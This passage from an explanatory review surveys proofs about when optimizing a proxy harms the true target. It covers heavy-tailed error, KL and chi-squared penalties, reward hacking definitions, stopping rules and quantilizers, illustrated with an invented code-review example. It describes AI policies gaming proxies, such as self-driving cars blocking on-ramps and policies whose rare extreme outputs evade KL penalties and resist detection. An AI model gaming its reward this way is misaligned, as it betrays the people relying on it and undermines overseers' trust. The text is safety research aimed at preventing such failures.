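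When the target also follows a power law, the result depends on whether the target or the error has the heavier tail. If the target does, the correlation approaches 1 as selection gets stricter, and the score becomes an excellent guide to the target among the top scorers. If the error does, the correlation turns negative, but this can require very strict selection. In the paper's examples, the error's standard deviation is 1/256 of the target's. The damage starts when one keeps roughly the top 1 in 256 if the target is bounded, and about the top 1 in 4 million if it follows a power law.

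El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the early onset to derive a rough warning against keeping a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation across all cases. At ρ = 0.9 this means keeping at least the top 49%, and at ρ = 0.99 the top 14%. But when the error was normal and the correlation was only 0.71, keeping one procedure in 1,000 worked well. A company therefore can't decide how selective to be from an ordinary correlation unless it also knows something about the tails.

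As noted earlier, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) define weak and strong by the expected target, whereas the 2024 definitions use the correlation. The case of a bounded target with power-law error is strong under the 2024 definitions, because the correlation turns negative, but weak under the 2025 ones, because the target ends at its average.

### When the error depends on the target

Independence between error and true value is the least realistic assumption in these proofs. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* considers AI-generated research plans that people rate, and suggests that complicated plans are likely to vary more in value and be harder to rate. Something similar could be true of review procedures.

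Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption in two cases. In the first, G and ξ are jointly normal with covariance c. For high thresholds m, the expected target among cases scoring above m is then close to

m × (Var(G) + c) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ) + 2c),

which reduces to m / (1 + σ²) when c is zero and Var(G) is 1. Suppose the error's variance is half the target's. Each extra point of score is worth 0.67 points of target with no covariance, 0.62 if c = 0.3, and 0.78 if c = −0.3. Negative covariance helps because the error then partly hides good cases, so a case that scores well anyway must be very good. The result remains benign provided that the target varies more than the error. Without that condition, it can fail: with an error variance of 4 and a covariance of −1.5, each extra point of score *lowers* the target by a quarter of a point. A company would notice this quickly, though, because the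 score would correlate negatively with the target in ordinary data too.

The second case combines an exponential target with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large when the target is small. As the score threshold m rises, the expected target approaches zero, its minimum, whereas with an independent error it would return to its average of 1. If the error's density falls as x⁻ᵇ, the expected target falls in proportion to 1/mᵇ⁻¹. A lighter tail (a larger b) makes the decline faster, because only cases with a very small target then produce large errors. With errors that start at 1, selecting scores above 100 leaves an expected target of about one ten-thousandth if b = 3 and one millionth if b = 4.

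El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a worse example, in which the expected target falls without bound as selection on the score gets stronger. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the target, but its tail is thicker at lower values of the target.

Light tails remove the problem only if the variables are jointly normal or independent. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the target is standard normal and the error is normal with variance 4 when the target lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Very high scores come almost entirely from the noisy middle group, so the expected target stays below 1 however high the threshold. (They give the limit as 0, but higher targets within the group need smaller errors to reach the threshold, which makes the limit 1.) If we move the noise to cases with targets between −2 and −1, the limit becomes −1, which is worse than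 no selection. Yet the error averages zero at every level of the target, and score and target correlate positively overall. For the software company, this would mean that careless review procedures have erratic catch rates while careful ones have steady catch rates. A large enough search would then pick a careless procedure that had a lucky run.

### Why a KL penalty may not protect the target

Developers rarely select outputs directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a model to maximize its average score minus β times its KL divergence from the reference policy. They hope the penalty keeps the model close to behaviour that the reward model can judge accurately. Kwa and colleagues proved that when the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small divergence.

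The construction takes outputs that score above some large t and raises their combined probability to c/t, for a constant c. Everything else keeps its relative frequency. The average score rises by at least about c, because outputs worth more than t now appear a fraction c/t of the time. Suppose the probability of a score above t under the reference policy is t⁻³, and let c = 10:

- At t = 1,000, the policy produces extreme outputs 1% of the time. The average score rises by about 15, and the divergence is about 0.15 nats.
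- At t = 1,000,000, it produces them once in 100,000 outputs. The average score again rises by about 15, but the divergence is only about 0.0003 nats.

For a standard normal score, the cheapest way to raise the average by 15 costs 15²/2, or 112.5 nats.

A light-tailed target does not improve, because a policy with a divergence near zero must have an average target close to the reference policy's. This argument does not require the error to be independent of the target. The failure is also hard to observe, since the policy behaves normally in all but a tiny share of cases. An earlier write-up, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* (2024), called the failure "impossible" to detect from the policy's actions. A commenter objected that such extreme rewards would stand out during training, and the post now says "difficult".

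Light-tailed errors are safe if they are independent of the target. The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each output's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(M/β). With M = G + ξ, this factor splits into exp(G/β) × exp(ξ/β). If G and ξ are independent, the target's distribution shifts exactly as it would have without any error, and the error only adds to the divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that when both have light tails and the target has no upper limit, the expected target grows without limit as β goes to zero. The argument fails for heavy-tailed error because the average of exp(ξ/β) is infinite, so no such policy exists.

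The theorem on heavy tails shows that bad policies with high scores exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both the score and the divergence, which could still raise the target. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed level. In that case, if a model's score is already large, making its rare extreme outputs more extreme can raise the score further, while letting the quality of its ordinary outputs fall lowers the score only a little.

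Bounding the score prevents the construction, because no output can then receive an enormous score. Capping how far the odds of any action can rise above its odds under the reference policy also prevents it. But bounding the score can distort the goal. For example, a share-trading agent with clipped rewards has no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

The public reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails, yet Gao and colleagues, using OpenAI's reward models, observed the target falling as optimization continued. Kwa and colleagues think the target fell because the error depended on it, although they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the public ones.

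### How much information a safe proxy needs

In the selection model, selecting by a worthless score yields the average of the reference distribution. For a company choosing among its usual review procedures, that average is the status quo. The bit-counting proof by Marklund and colleagues concerns an agent capable enough to move far from the status quo, and the average over everything such an agent could bring about may be much worse.

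In this model, an outcome is a complete course of events, and the true reward assigns each outcome a value between −1 and 1. Both the true reward and the proxy are *consequentialist*, meaning that they depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent produced them. The designer fixes the proxy in advance, without knowing how the environment works. The agent does know, and it picks whichever policy maximizes the expected proxy reward.

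They measure the designer's contribution by the *mutual information* between the true reward and the proxy, which is how much learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. If the designer sends a message of fixed length and the agent builds the proxy from it, the message must have at least as many bits as the mutual information. A set of 100,000 comparisons with two possible answers each can therefore supply at most 100,000 bits about the designer's preferences, provided that the choice of pairs does not depend on those preferences. Any other data about the preferences used to build the proxy also counts towards the total.

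Two baselines define what counts as a catastrophe. The *contemporary value* is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without information about the environment or the true reward. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little damage. The *primordial value*, V̄, is the best expected true reward when a fully informed agent maximizes a reward function that contains no such information. For example, a superintelligent robot that maximizes an untrained network's output might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. V̄ is assumed to be at least zero. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold V†, which lies between V̄ + σ̄/2 and the contemporary value, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the primordial scenario.

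The main theorem states that if the agent's expected true reward is at least V†, then

mutual information ≥ (1/p) × KL(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

The KL term compares two coins whose probabilities of heads are the numbers given. The term p is the highest probability, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. The theorem requires that the rewards of different outcomes be independent draws from one distribution, and that what the agent can attain carry no information about what is good.

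A simplified case explains the product. All outcomes fall at random into 1/p groups, and only one group turns out to be attainable. The designer does not know which, so the proxy must rank a safe outcome first in nearly every group. For each group, the designer must supply the number of bits given by the KL term, and these bits add up across groups.

Suppose V† = 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.001 and p = one in a million. The KL term is then about 4 bits, so the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. That is 40 times what 100,000 comparisons could supply, but only half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues have much larger numbers in mind. For a coding agent that runs an energy grid, an outcome is the whole future record of prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one might take terabytes, and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of them. But the number of bits in their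 bound depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long their descriptions are. If one record in a thousand were safe, about ten bits would identify a safe one, whatever the records' length. The bound is prohibitive only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare or any particular outcome is extremely unlikely to be attainable.

Generalization could also weaken the bound. In the version that allows generalization within groups of outcomes, p becomes the chance of reaching a given group. If a capable agent could nearly always reach something in a safe group, 1/p would be close to 1. Marklund and colleagues argue that generalization probably won't help much in the coding example, but they assume there that either all outcomes in a group are attainable or none are.

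Their proof of Goldilocks' law, the claim that limited capability yields value, returns to the target-plus-error model, with a proxy equal to a small multiple η of the true reward plus independent normal noise. The agent now maximizes λ times the expected proxy reward minus its KL divergence from a uniform choice among the best uninformed policies, so λ measures optimization pressure. As λ increases from 0, the agent's true performance initially rises at a rate of η times the average variance in true value among those policies. A little pressure therefore improves on the contemporary value as long as the policies differ in value. The designer can keep the proxy within any budget of bits by making η small. The theorem does not specify a value for λ or guarantee a large gain. It also proves only that a suitable proxy exists, and a company's actual proxy may not be one.

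According to the paper's abstract, the results apply to any objective that modern industrial AI development produces. The paper's conclusion qualifies this claim. Developers usually stop training early and then freeze the model, so a deployed system does not explicitly maximize such an objective. Whether it might behave as if it did remains an open question. The bound also does not cover cases where designers keep updating the proxy while the agent acts.

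### Errors in the planted-fault score

For the software company, let M be the share of planted faults that a review procedure catches and G the share of harmful real faults it catches. Both lie between 0 and 1, so the error cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. The score also cannot go to infinity, so the limit theorems apply only as approximations. Kwa and colleagues call a bounded error effectively heavy-tailed if it can be large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

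Part of the error comes from chance, and the company can calculate how much. If it plants 50 faults and tests 1,000 procedures that each catch 90% of such faults in the long run, about five will score 100% by luck. Planting more faults reduces this part of the error.

The rest comes from real differences between catching planted faults and catching harmful ones, and here the company needs to know whether a few procedures have enormous errors. Suppose that 999 procedures in 1,000 catch both kinds equally well, at rates averaging 70% with a standard deviation of 5 points. The remaining one has learned what planted faults look like, and catches all of them but only 30% of real ones. If the company tries ten procedures and keeps the best scorer, it can expect to catch about 77% of real faults. If it tries 1,000, it will probably draw at least one of the bad procedures, and the expected rate falls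 to about 51%, well below the average procedure's 70%. (These numbers are invented, and the example leaves aside reviewers who change their behaviour because the company scores them, which calls for a different kind of model.)

In this example, a random sample of 100 procedures has a 90% chance of containing none of the bad ones. The planted-fault score would then match the real catch rate perfectly, and the company would have no warning. The company would have to check about 3,000 procedures against real faults to be 95% confident of seeing at least one of a kind that occurs once in 1,000.

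Kwa and colleagues had the same problem with reward models. They scored 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a language model, and most of the reward distributions looked light-tailed. Because sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of over 13 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. They still could not rule out heavier tails, because there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

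The company also has to decide how to count harm. If G measures financial losses instead of the share of faults caught, one missed fault could make it very negative while M stays below 1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that in such cases the large positive errors are the target's large negative values. They speculate that the danger then depends mostly on whether the target's good or bad extremes are heavier. To find out, the company would need records of how much its worst missed faults have cost, which a catch rate does not include.

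Which procedures the company checks matters as much as how many it checks. In the invented example, checking ten procedures at random against real faults finds a bad one about 1% of the time. Checking the ten highest scorers out of 1,000 finds a bad one whenever the 1,000 include one, which happens about 63% of the time.

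## Proofs of when a proxy stays safe to optimize

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell made an incomplete proxy safe by holding the attributes it omits fixed or by changing the proxy in time. Error that is light-tailed and independent of the target does little harm even without such measures. Other proofs concern how closely a proxy must agree with the target, or how closely an optimizer must keep to familiar behaviour, to prevent the target from falling. Most of them concern an agent that makes a series of decisions. The agent's *policy* gives the probability that it takes each action in each situation, or *state*. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in a given state, while a stochastic one may randomize.

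### Unhackable pairs of rewards

The strictest condition is that a higher proxy score never comes with a lower target value. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions *hackable* on a set of policies if they rank at least two of those policies in opposite orders, and *unhackable* otherwise. A tie under one of the rewards does not count as a reversal. Some unhackable pairs are uninteresting, either because one reward is the same for every policy (a *trivial* reward) or because both rewards rank all policies in the same order (*equivalent* rewards).

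In their example, a household robot decides which of three rooms to clean. The owner values the rooms equally, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. The proxy and the owner's values form an unhackable pair, because a higher proxy score requires cleaning at least one more counted room, so the owner is no worse off even if the robot stops cleaning the kitchen. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one.

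Even the first proxy fails if the robot can randomize. A robot that cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on half of all days gives the owner 1.5 clean rooms a day on average but scores only 0.5. If it switches to cleaning only the attic every day, its score rises to 1, but the owner gets just one clean room a day.

Skalse and colleagues prove that something like this happens on any set of policies with volume, meaning that it contains some policy whose action probabilities can all change slightly, in any combination, without leaving the set. On such a set, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent (Theorem 1). The reason is that expected reward is linear in a policy's *visit counts*, which record how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. Let p and t be the proxy and the target written as vectors, without any components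 that make no difference between policies. If they point in different directions, consider the step

d = p/|p| − t/|t|.

If θ is the angle between p and t, this step changes the proxy by |p|(1 − cos θ), which is positive, and the target by −|t|(1 − cos θ), which is negative. A small step along d therefore raises the proxy and lowers the target. Such a step is impossible only if p and t point the same way, which makes them equivalent, or if either is zero, which makes that one trivial.

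The set of all stochastic policies has volume, and so does the set of policies whose proxy reward is within some ε of the maximum. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy therefore does not help.

The result changes if the optimizer must choose from a finite list. For any target and any finite list of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that some non-trivial proxy is unhackable without being equivalent to the target. They gradually rotate the target's vector until two policies swap places in the ranking. The two policies tie just before they swap, and the definition allows ties. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. A linear reward can only rise, fall or stay constant along a line, so it cannot tie some policies and separate others.

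A small case shows what this means for the software company. Suppose it has three review procedures:

| Procedure | Planted faults caught | Real faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% |
| B | 80% | 60% |
| C | 90% | 85% |

Both columns rank the procedures in the same order, so the planted-fault score is safe to optimize on this list. But if the company sends each change to A or C at random, it catches 75% of planted faults and 67.5% of real ones. B catches more planted faults than this mixture but fewer real ones. To certify that the score is unhackable, the company would have to rank every available procedure, and every mixture it might use, by real catch rate, and it would then no longer need the score.

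Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a reversal even if no optimizer would ever find it. A dishwashing robot that solved climate change, for example, would score low on the proxy and high on the target, but there is no need to worry that training will produce one. They also stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked.

A test can also go wrong when its reward is right but its environment is inaccurate. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* finds that when agents plan in an inaccurate model of the world, reversals are practically unavoidable on large sets of policies. The reassuring theorem about finite lists does not extend to this case, because expected reward is not linear in the model's probabilities. A planted-fault test resembles such a model because it rewards reviewers for catching faults but gives them an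 artificial mix of faults.

### The angle between proxy and target

A proxy that misranks some policies may still be safe to optimize up to a point. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, work out where that point is. They represent each policy by its visit counts, or *occupancy measure*. The occupancy measures of all policies form a convex polytope, a flat-faced shape whose corners are deterministic policies. With two states and two actions, the polytope is a polygon.

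Because expected reward is linear in visit counts, the proxy and the target each correspond to a direction in this space. The angle θ between these directions measures how much the proxy and target disagree, and is zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order.

Training starts inside the polytope, and Karwowski and colleagues assume that it roughly follows the path along which the proxy rises fastest. Until the path meets a face, it runs in the proxy's direction. If both reward vectors have length 1, each unit of distance along this stretch raises the target by cos θ, so the target rises as long as θ is below 90°. At a face, the probability of some action has reached zero and cannot fall further, so the path has to continue along the face, which may lower the target. This can happen only if θ is larger than the angle between the proxy's direction and the perpendicular to the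 face, so the danger is greatest when the path hits a face almost head-on.

For example, a path might turn twice in a polygon with θ = 30°. The target's direction could lie on either side of the proxy's, so the path could be turning away from the target or towards it.

| Part of the path | Proxy gain per unit of distance | Target gain if the path turns away | Target gain if the path turns towards it |
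|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| After a 40° turn | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| After another 30° turn | 0.34 | −0.17 | 0.77 |

The designer can observe the proxy gains but cannot tell which of the two target columns applies. Theorem 1 gives a stopping rule that doesn't require knowing this. Some target within θ of the proxy falls during a step exactly when the proxy gains less than sin θ per unit of distance, again for a proxy vector of length 1. Here θ is 30° and sin θ is 0.5, so the designer should stop before the last part of the path, where the proxy gains less than 0.5 per unit of distance. The proof uses the fact that this gain is the cosine of the angle between the step and the proxy. If the gain is below sin θ, that angle exceeds 90° − θ. A target at angle θ from the proxy, on the side away from the step, is then more than 90° from the step, so it falls.

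Along a path of steepest ascent, the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases, so no part of the path after the stopping point would pass the test. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this stopping point has the highest guaranteed target value of any point on the path (Corollary 1).

Stopping early forgoes gains in the target if the path was turning towards it. The paper also bounds this loss, stating that the target ends up below its maximum by at most the polytope's diameter minus cos θ times the distance from the start. The proof assumes that the target has gained cos θ for every unit of that distance. This is correct up to the first face but can overstate the gain after a turn, as the 0.34 in the table shows. The bound is therefore guaranteed only for runs that stop at the first face.

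To estimate how common the rise and fall is, Karwowski and colleagues generated random environments, including grids, grids with a cliff, trees and random transition tables. In each one, they made a series of proxies by blending a random target with a second random reward in different proportions. The target rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. The fall tended to be larger when the angle was larger and when the agent gave more weight to future rewards, while the number of states made no significant difference. The 19.3% is weak evidence of how often real proxies fail, because it includes very small falls and the rewards were random rather than attempts to describe a goal.

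The stopping rule prevented the fall in every case, but on average it lost 10% to 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. For the random transition tables, the average loss was about 10% but the median was only about 0.1%, so most runs lost almost nothing and some lost a lot.

The rule needs an upper limit on θ. If the limit is too high, training stops earlier than necessary. If it is too low, the target may fall as far as it would have without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using the stopping point as a signal to collect more information about the target and update the proxy.

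In one simple case, the software company assigns each change at random to one of its procedures. A policy is then a list of probabilities, and cos θ is the correlation between planted and real catch rates across the procedures, all weighted equally. A correlation of 0.9 corresponds to an angle θ of about 26°. To certify a limit on θ, the company would have to measure real catch rates across the whole range of possible procedures, including ones that nobody normally uses.

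### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also start from a correlation, but they weight behaviour by how often it currently occurs. They argue that people choose a proxy because it tracks the target under some ordinary pattern of behaviour, which they call the reference policy. A proxy is *r-correlated* if it has a positive correlation r with the target across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. They define reward hacking as optimizing the proxy and getting a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy. This definition is more lenient than that of Skalse and colleagues, because a proxy that misranks many policies can still be optimized without the true reward falling below the reference policy's.

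In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. The target is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed, which correlates with the target under typical driving. Cars trained to maximize average speed blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the change in the target (Theorem 5.1):

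(target gain)/σ_G ≥ (1/r) × [(proxy gain)/σ_M − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Gains are relative to the reference policy, and σ_G and σ_M are the standard deviations of target and proxy under that policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure has moved from the reference policy's. It is the average, over the states and actions the new policy visits, of the new policy's visit frequency divided by the reference policy's, minus 1.

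To derive the bound, we rescale the proxy and the target to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The proxy is then r times the target plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder, which also has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the target. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to the new policy can raise the average of the remainder by at most √χ². Subtracting the remainder's largest possible contribution from the proxy gain and dividing by r gives the bound.

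The invented set of 1,000 review procedures described earlier, in which the score is accurate for all but one bad procedure, is a useful test. If the reference policy picks a procedure at random, r is about 0.91. Now let the company pick at random from only the highest scorers:

| Procedures kept | χ² | Guaranteed change in real catch rate | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 500 | 1 | +2.1 points | +3.9 points |
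| Top 100 | 9 | +2.8 points | +8.3 points |
| Top 10 | 99 | −7.0 points | +8.2 points |
| Top 1 | 999 | −42.3 points | −40.0 points |

The bound guarantees an improvement under mild selection and is close to the actual result under the most extreme selection. For the top ten, it does not rule out a loss, though the actual result is a gain.

To apply the bound, the company would need real catch rates for a sample of its ordinary procedures and an estimate of how far selection has moved it from ordinary practice. The sample would have to be large, because a small one would probably miss the bad procedure. If it did, the estimated correlation would be exactly 1 and the penalty term would be zero, so the bound would appear to guarantee an improvement however strongly the company selected.

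Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalizing chi-squared divergence instead of the usual KL divergence. KL averages the logarithm of the frequency ratio, whereas chi-squared averages the ratio minus 1. An output that becomes 1,000 times as common adds 6.9 to the first average and 999 to the second, before weighting by how often it occurs. The chi-squared penalty closes the loophole that Kwa and colleagues found for heavy-tailed error. In the more extreme of the two cases described earlier, the policy has a tiny KL divergence but a chi-squared divergence of about 100 million.

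Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend comparing occupancy measures instead of action probabilities, because small differences in action can lead to very different states over a long task. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that tended to give slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's actions, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can give a general lower bound on the change in the target. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two comparisons are the same.

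The experiments covered five environments. Without a penalty, optimizing the proxy lowered the target below its reference level in all of them. In the diabetes simulation, true reward fell from −72,600 to −599,000. A KL penalty on actions kept it at −73,400, about where it started, and a chi-squared penalty on occupancy measures raised it to −47,600. The evidence that chi-squared penalties work better than KL penalties is weaker than the evidence that penalizing occupancy measures works better than penalizing action probabilities. In the language-model experiment, true reward rose from 16.37 to 16.81 with KL and to 16.94 with chi-squared, and the gap between the two penalties was smaller than the spread among the KL runs. In a simulated pandemic, the best result came from a KL penalty on the states visited. The comparison also uses the penalty strength that gave each method its highest true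 reward, and a developer who cannot observe the target cannot choose the strength that way.

### Low average error and limited selection

A reward model that predicts people's judgements well on ordinary outputs should count as a correlated proxy, as Laidlaw and colleagues point out, but it may still be hackable. Low average error on the training data therefore doesn't guarantee a good result after optimization. The strength of any guarantee depends on how far the optimized policy moves from that data.

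*Regret* is the difference in target value between the best available policy and the policy with the highest proxy score. Since the highest-scoring policy does at least as well on the proxy as the best one, regret is at most the sum of the proxy's errors on the two policies. If a policy produces no output more than C times as often as it appears in the data, its average error is at most C times the average error in the data. Over all 1,000 invented procedures, the planted-fault score is off by only 0.07 points on average. Full optimization selects a single procedure, so C is 1,000 and the error can reach 70 points, which it does. The thin spike that Cross and colleagues added to a proxy is an extreme case in which C has no limit. To use such a bound, the company would have to measure the score's average error on a known distribution of procedures and know how rare the best and highest-scoring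 procedures might be in that distribution.

A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), limits C directly. It takes a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q. This makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution. If each action's hidden harm is zero or more, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of q = 0.1, where expected harm is at most ten times as high. The bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Best-of-n similarly makes no output more than n times as likely as before.

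A company that picks at random from the top 100 of its 1,000 procedures is using a quantilizer with q = 0.1. The hidden cost is the amount by which the score overstates the real catch rate, which averages 0.07 points across all procedures. The expected overstatement is therefore at most 0.7 points for the top 100, 7 points for the top ten and 70 points for the single best. In this example, the actual overstatements equal these limits. The limits are much more informative than the chi-squared bound because they also use the fact that the score never understates the real catch rate.

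The guarantee depends heavily on that fact. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits performance into the proxy reward and an implicit reward the proxy misses, and assumes the implicit reward averages at least −k in the base distribution. If the implicit reward is never positive, a quantilizer's expected performance is at least its expected proxy reward minus k/q. If the implicit reward can be as high as c, the guarantee drops by a further c(1 − q)/q, because common hidden benefits can offset rare hidden harms in the base distribution's average. If real catch rates might exceed the score by up to 5 points, the guarantee for the top 100 procedures would drop by another 45 points. If the implicit reward has no limit in either direction, only imitating the base distribution has any guarantee.

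Carey also tested quantilizers on a simulated car, a simulated hopping robot and a pinball video game. On all three, they did better than reinforcement learning, which exploited the proxy. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better than imitating human demonstrations on the hopping robot, but quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks is therefore too broad. The guarantee applied only to pinball, but the quantilizers there were approximations learned from 380 recorded games.

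The protection weakens when a quantilizer makes many decisions in a row. Ten decisions at q = 0.1 can make a given sequence of actions up to 10 billion times as likely as under the base distribution. MIRI lists repeated games as a weakness, along with the method's strong dependence on the base distribution. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to multi-step decisions by assuming that costs are independent, and shows that a computer can find the resulting policy in polynomial time.

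To certify the quantilizer bound, the company would have to sample procedures from ordinary practice and measure how much the score overstates their real catch rates. It should count any understatement as zero so that hidden benefits cannot cancel hidden harms, which avoids Carey's problem. If it checked 3,000 procedures and found no overstatement, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 has any. Since a catch rate can be wrong by at most 100 points, the average overstatement would then be below 0.1 points, and the quantilizer's expected overstatement at q = 0.1 would be below 1 point. Measuring 3,000 real catch rates would take a lot of work, but the company would not have to find the bad procedures or understand why they score well.

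### Conditions, guarantees and required knowledge

The table lists what the company would need to know to rely on each result. In every case, a procedure's real catch rate must also stay the same once reviewers learn that the company rewards the score.

| Condition | Guarantee | Knowledge required for the planted-fault score |
|---|---|---|
| Score and target are unhackable | A higher score never means a lower target | The ranking of all available procedures and mixtures by real catch rate |
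| Angle between score and target is at most θ | The target does not fall if optimization stops in time | A limit on θ across all possible procedures, and the score gained per unit of distance |
| Score has correlation r with the target in ordinary practice | A minimum for the change in the target | Real catch rates in ordinary practice, including rare procedures, and the chi-squared divergence from it |
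| Score has low average error on the data | A maximum for regret | The average error, and a limit on C for both the best and the highest-scoring procedure |
| Company picks at random from the top fraction q | Expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times its ordinary level | The average overstatement in ordinary practice |

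## Proofs in which the measured party responds to the metric

Economists who study incentives allow for real catch rates to change once a company rewards the score. In their models, an employer announces how it will pay for a measured result, and a worker who knows the rule decides how to spend effort the employer can't see. The link between score and target then depends partly on the worker's choices, so a company can't infer it from records made before it started paying for the score.

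Proofs about reward functions are about which policy an optimizer will reach when the available policies and their true values are fixed. More can change under a catch-rate bonus. Reviewers get tired, have other duties and know how carefully they really read. The company can change what goes into the score and how much it pays for it, or pay nothing. An oversight score that applies to people is therefore closer to an employment contract than to a reward function. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) argues that AI reward functions go wrong for many of the reasons that contracts are incomplete, such as circumstances nobody thought of and outcomes nobody can verify.

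It is less clear that an AI system responds to promised pay. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, told a language model that its bonus and continued employment depended on success, and found no detectable effect on 60 short tasks (87% solved, against 90% without the message). The sample may be too small to detect a modest effect. Training on a score, however, changes a model whether or not anyone announces a reward.

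### A bonus for one of two tasks

The standard treatment is *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991). In a two-task version, a reviewer gives an amount of attention a to familiar kinds of fault, which the company plants and counts, and an amount b to unfamiliar kinds, which it cannot count. The reviewer takes some pride in both, finds both tiring, and receives a bonus of α for each unit of a:

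reviewer's payoff = αa + 6(a + b) − ½(a² + b²) − ½ab.

The last term makes each kind of attention more tiring the more the reviewer gives to the other. Setting both derivatives to zero gives a = 4 + 4α/3 and b = 4 − 2α/3, so the bonus raises familiar attention and lowers unfamiliar attention.

In the table, a unit of familiar attention is worth 2 to the company. The net gain is the change in value to the company plus the change in the reviewer's own payoff. The bonus cancels out because it only moves money from the company to the reviewer.

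| Bonus α | Familiar a | Unfamiliar b | Net gain if a unit of b is worth 1 | Net gain if a unit of b is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 0 | −6 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | −12 | −24 |

The best bonus in this example is 2 − v/2, where v is the value of a unit of unfamiliar attention, so it is 1.5 at v = 1 and zero at v = 4. If the tasks did not compete for attention, the best bonus would be 2, the full value of the measured task. In Holmström and Milgrom's general formula, a noisy score or a worker who dislikes risk lowers the best bonus further.

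The effect is more extreme when a reviewer's tiredness depends only on total attention. A reviewer without a bonus doesn't mind how that attention is split and can follow the company's instructions, but even a tiny bonus moves all of it to the faults that count toward the bonus. Holmström and Milgrom propose separating the jobs, so that one group does the measurable work for a bonus and another does the rest for a flat salary.

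Two assumptions matter most. The first is that the reviewer takes some pride in the work. A reviewer who didn't care at all would do nothing without a bonus, so distorted effort might be better than none. The second is that the tasks compete. If looking for one kind of fault made it easier to find the other, the last term in the payoff would be positive, a bonus would raise both kinds of attention, and the best bonus would be above 2.

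### Which cases the bonus rewards

A bonus can misdirect effort even when there is only one task. In *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992), George Baker considers workers who know more than their employer about where effort is most useful. In his model, how well the bonus works depends on whether effort raises the score most in the cases where it raises the target most. A score can track the target closely from month to month without meeting this condition.

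Suppose half of all code changes are routine and half are critical. An hour of attention adds 2 points to the score on a routine change but only 1 on a critical one, while it is worth 1 to the company on a routine change and 3 on a critical one. If h hours cost the reviewer h²/2, the ideal is one hour on each routine change and three on each critical one. With a bonus of 1 per point, reviewers spend two hours on each routine change and one on each critical one. The average net benefit is then 1.25 per change, half the ideal 2.5.

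No other bonus rate does better, and doubling this one reduces the net benefit to zero. The best bonus achieves a fraction cos² θ of the ideal benefit, where θ is the angle, here 45°, between the effects of effort on the score, (2, 1), and on the target, (1, 3). The angle in Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule plays a similar role, but it compares rewards across policies, while Baker's compares the effects of effort.

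### When a score can bring about real improvement

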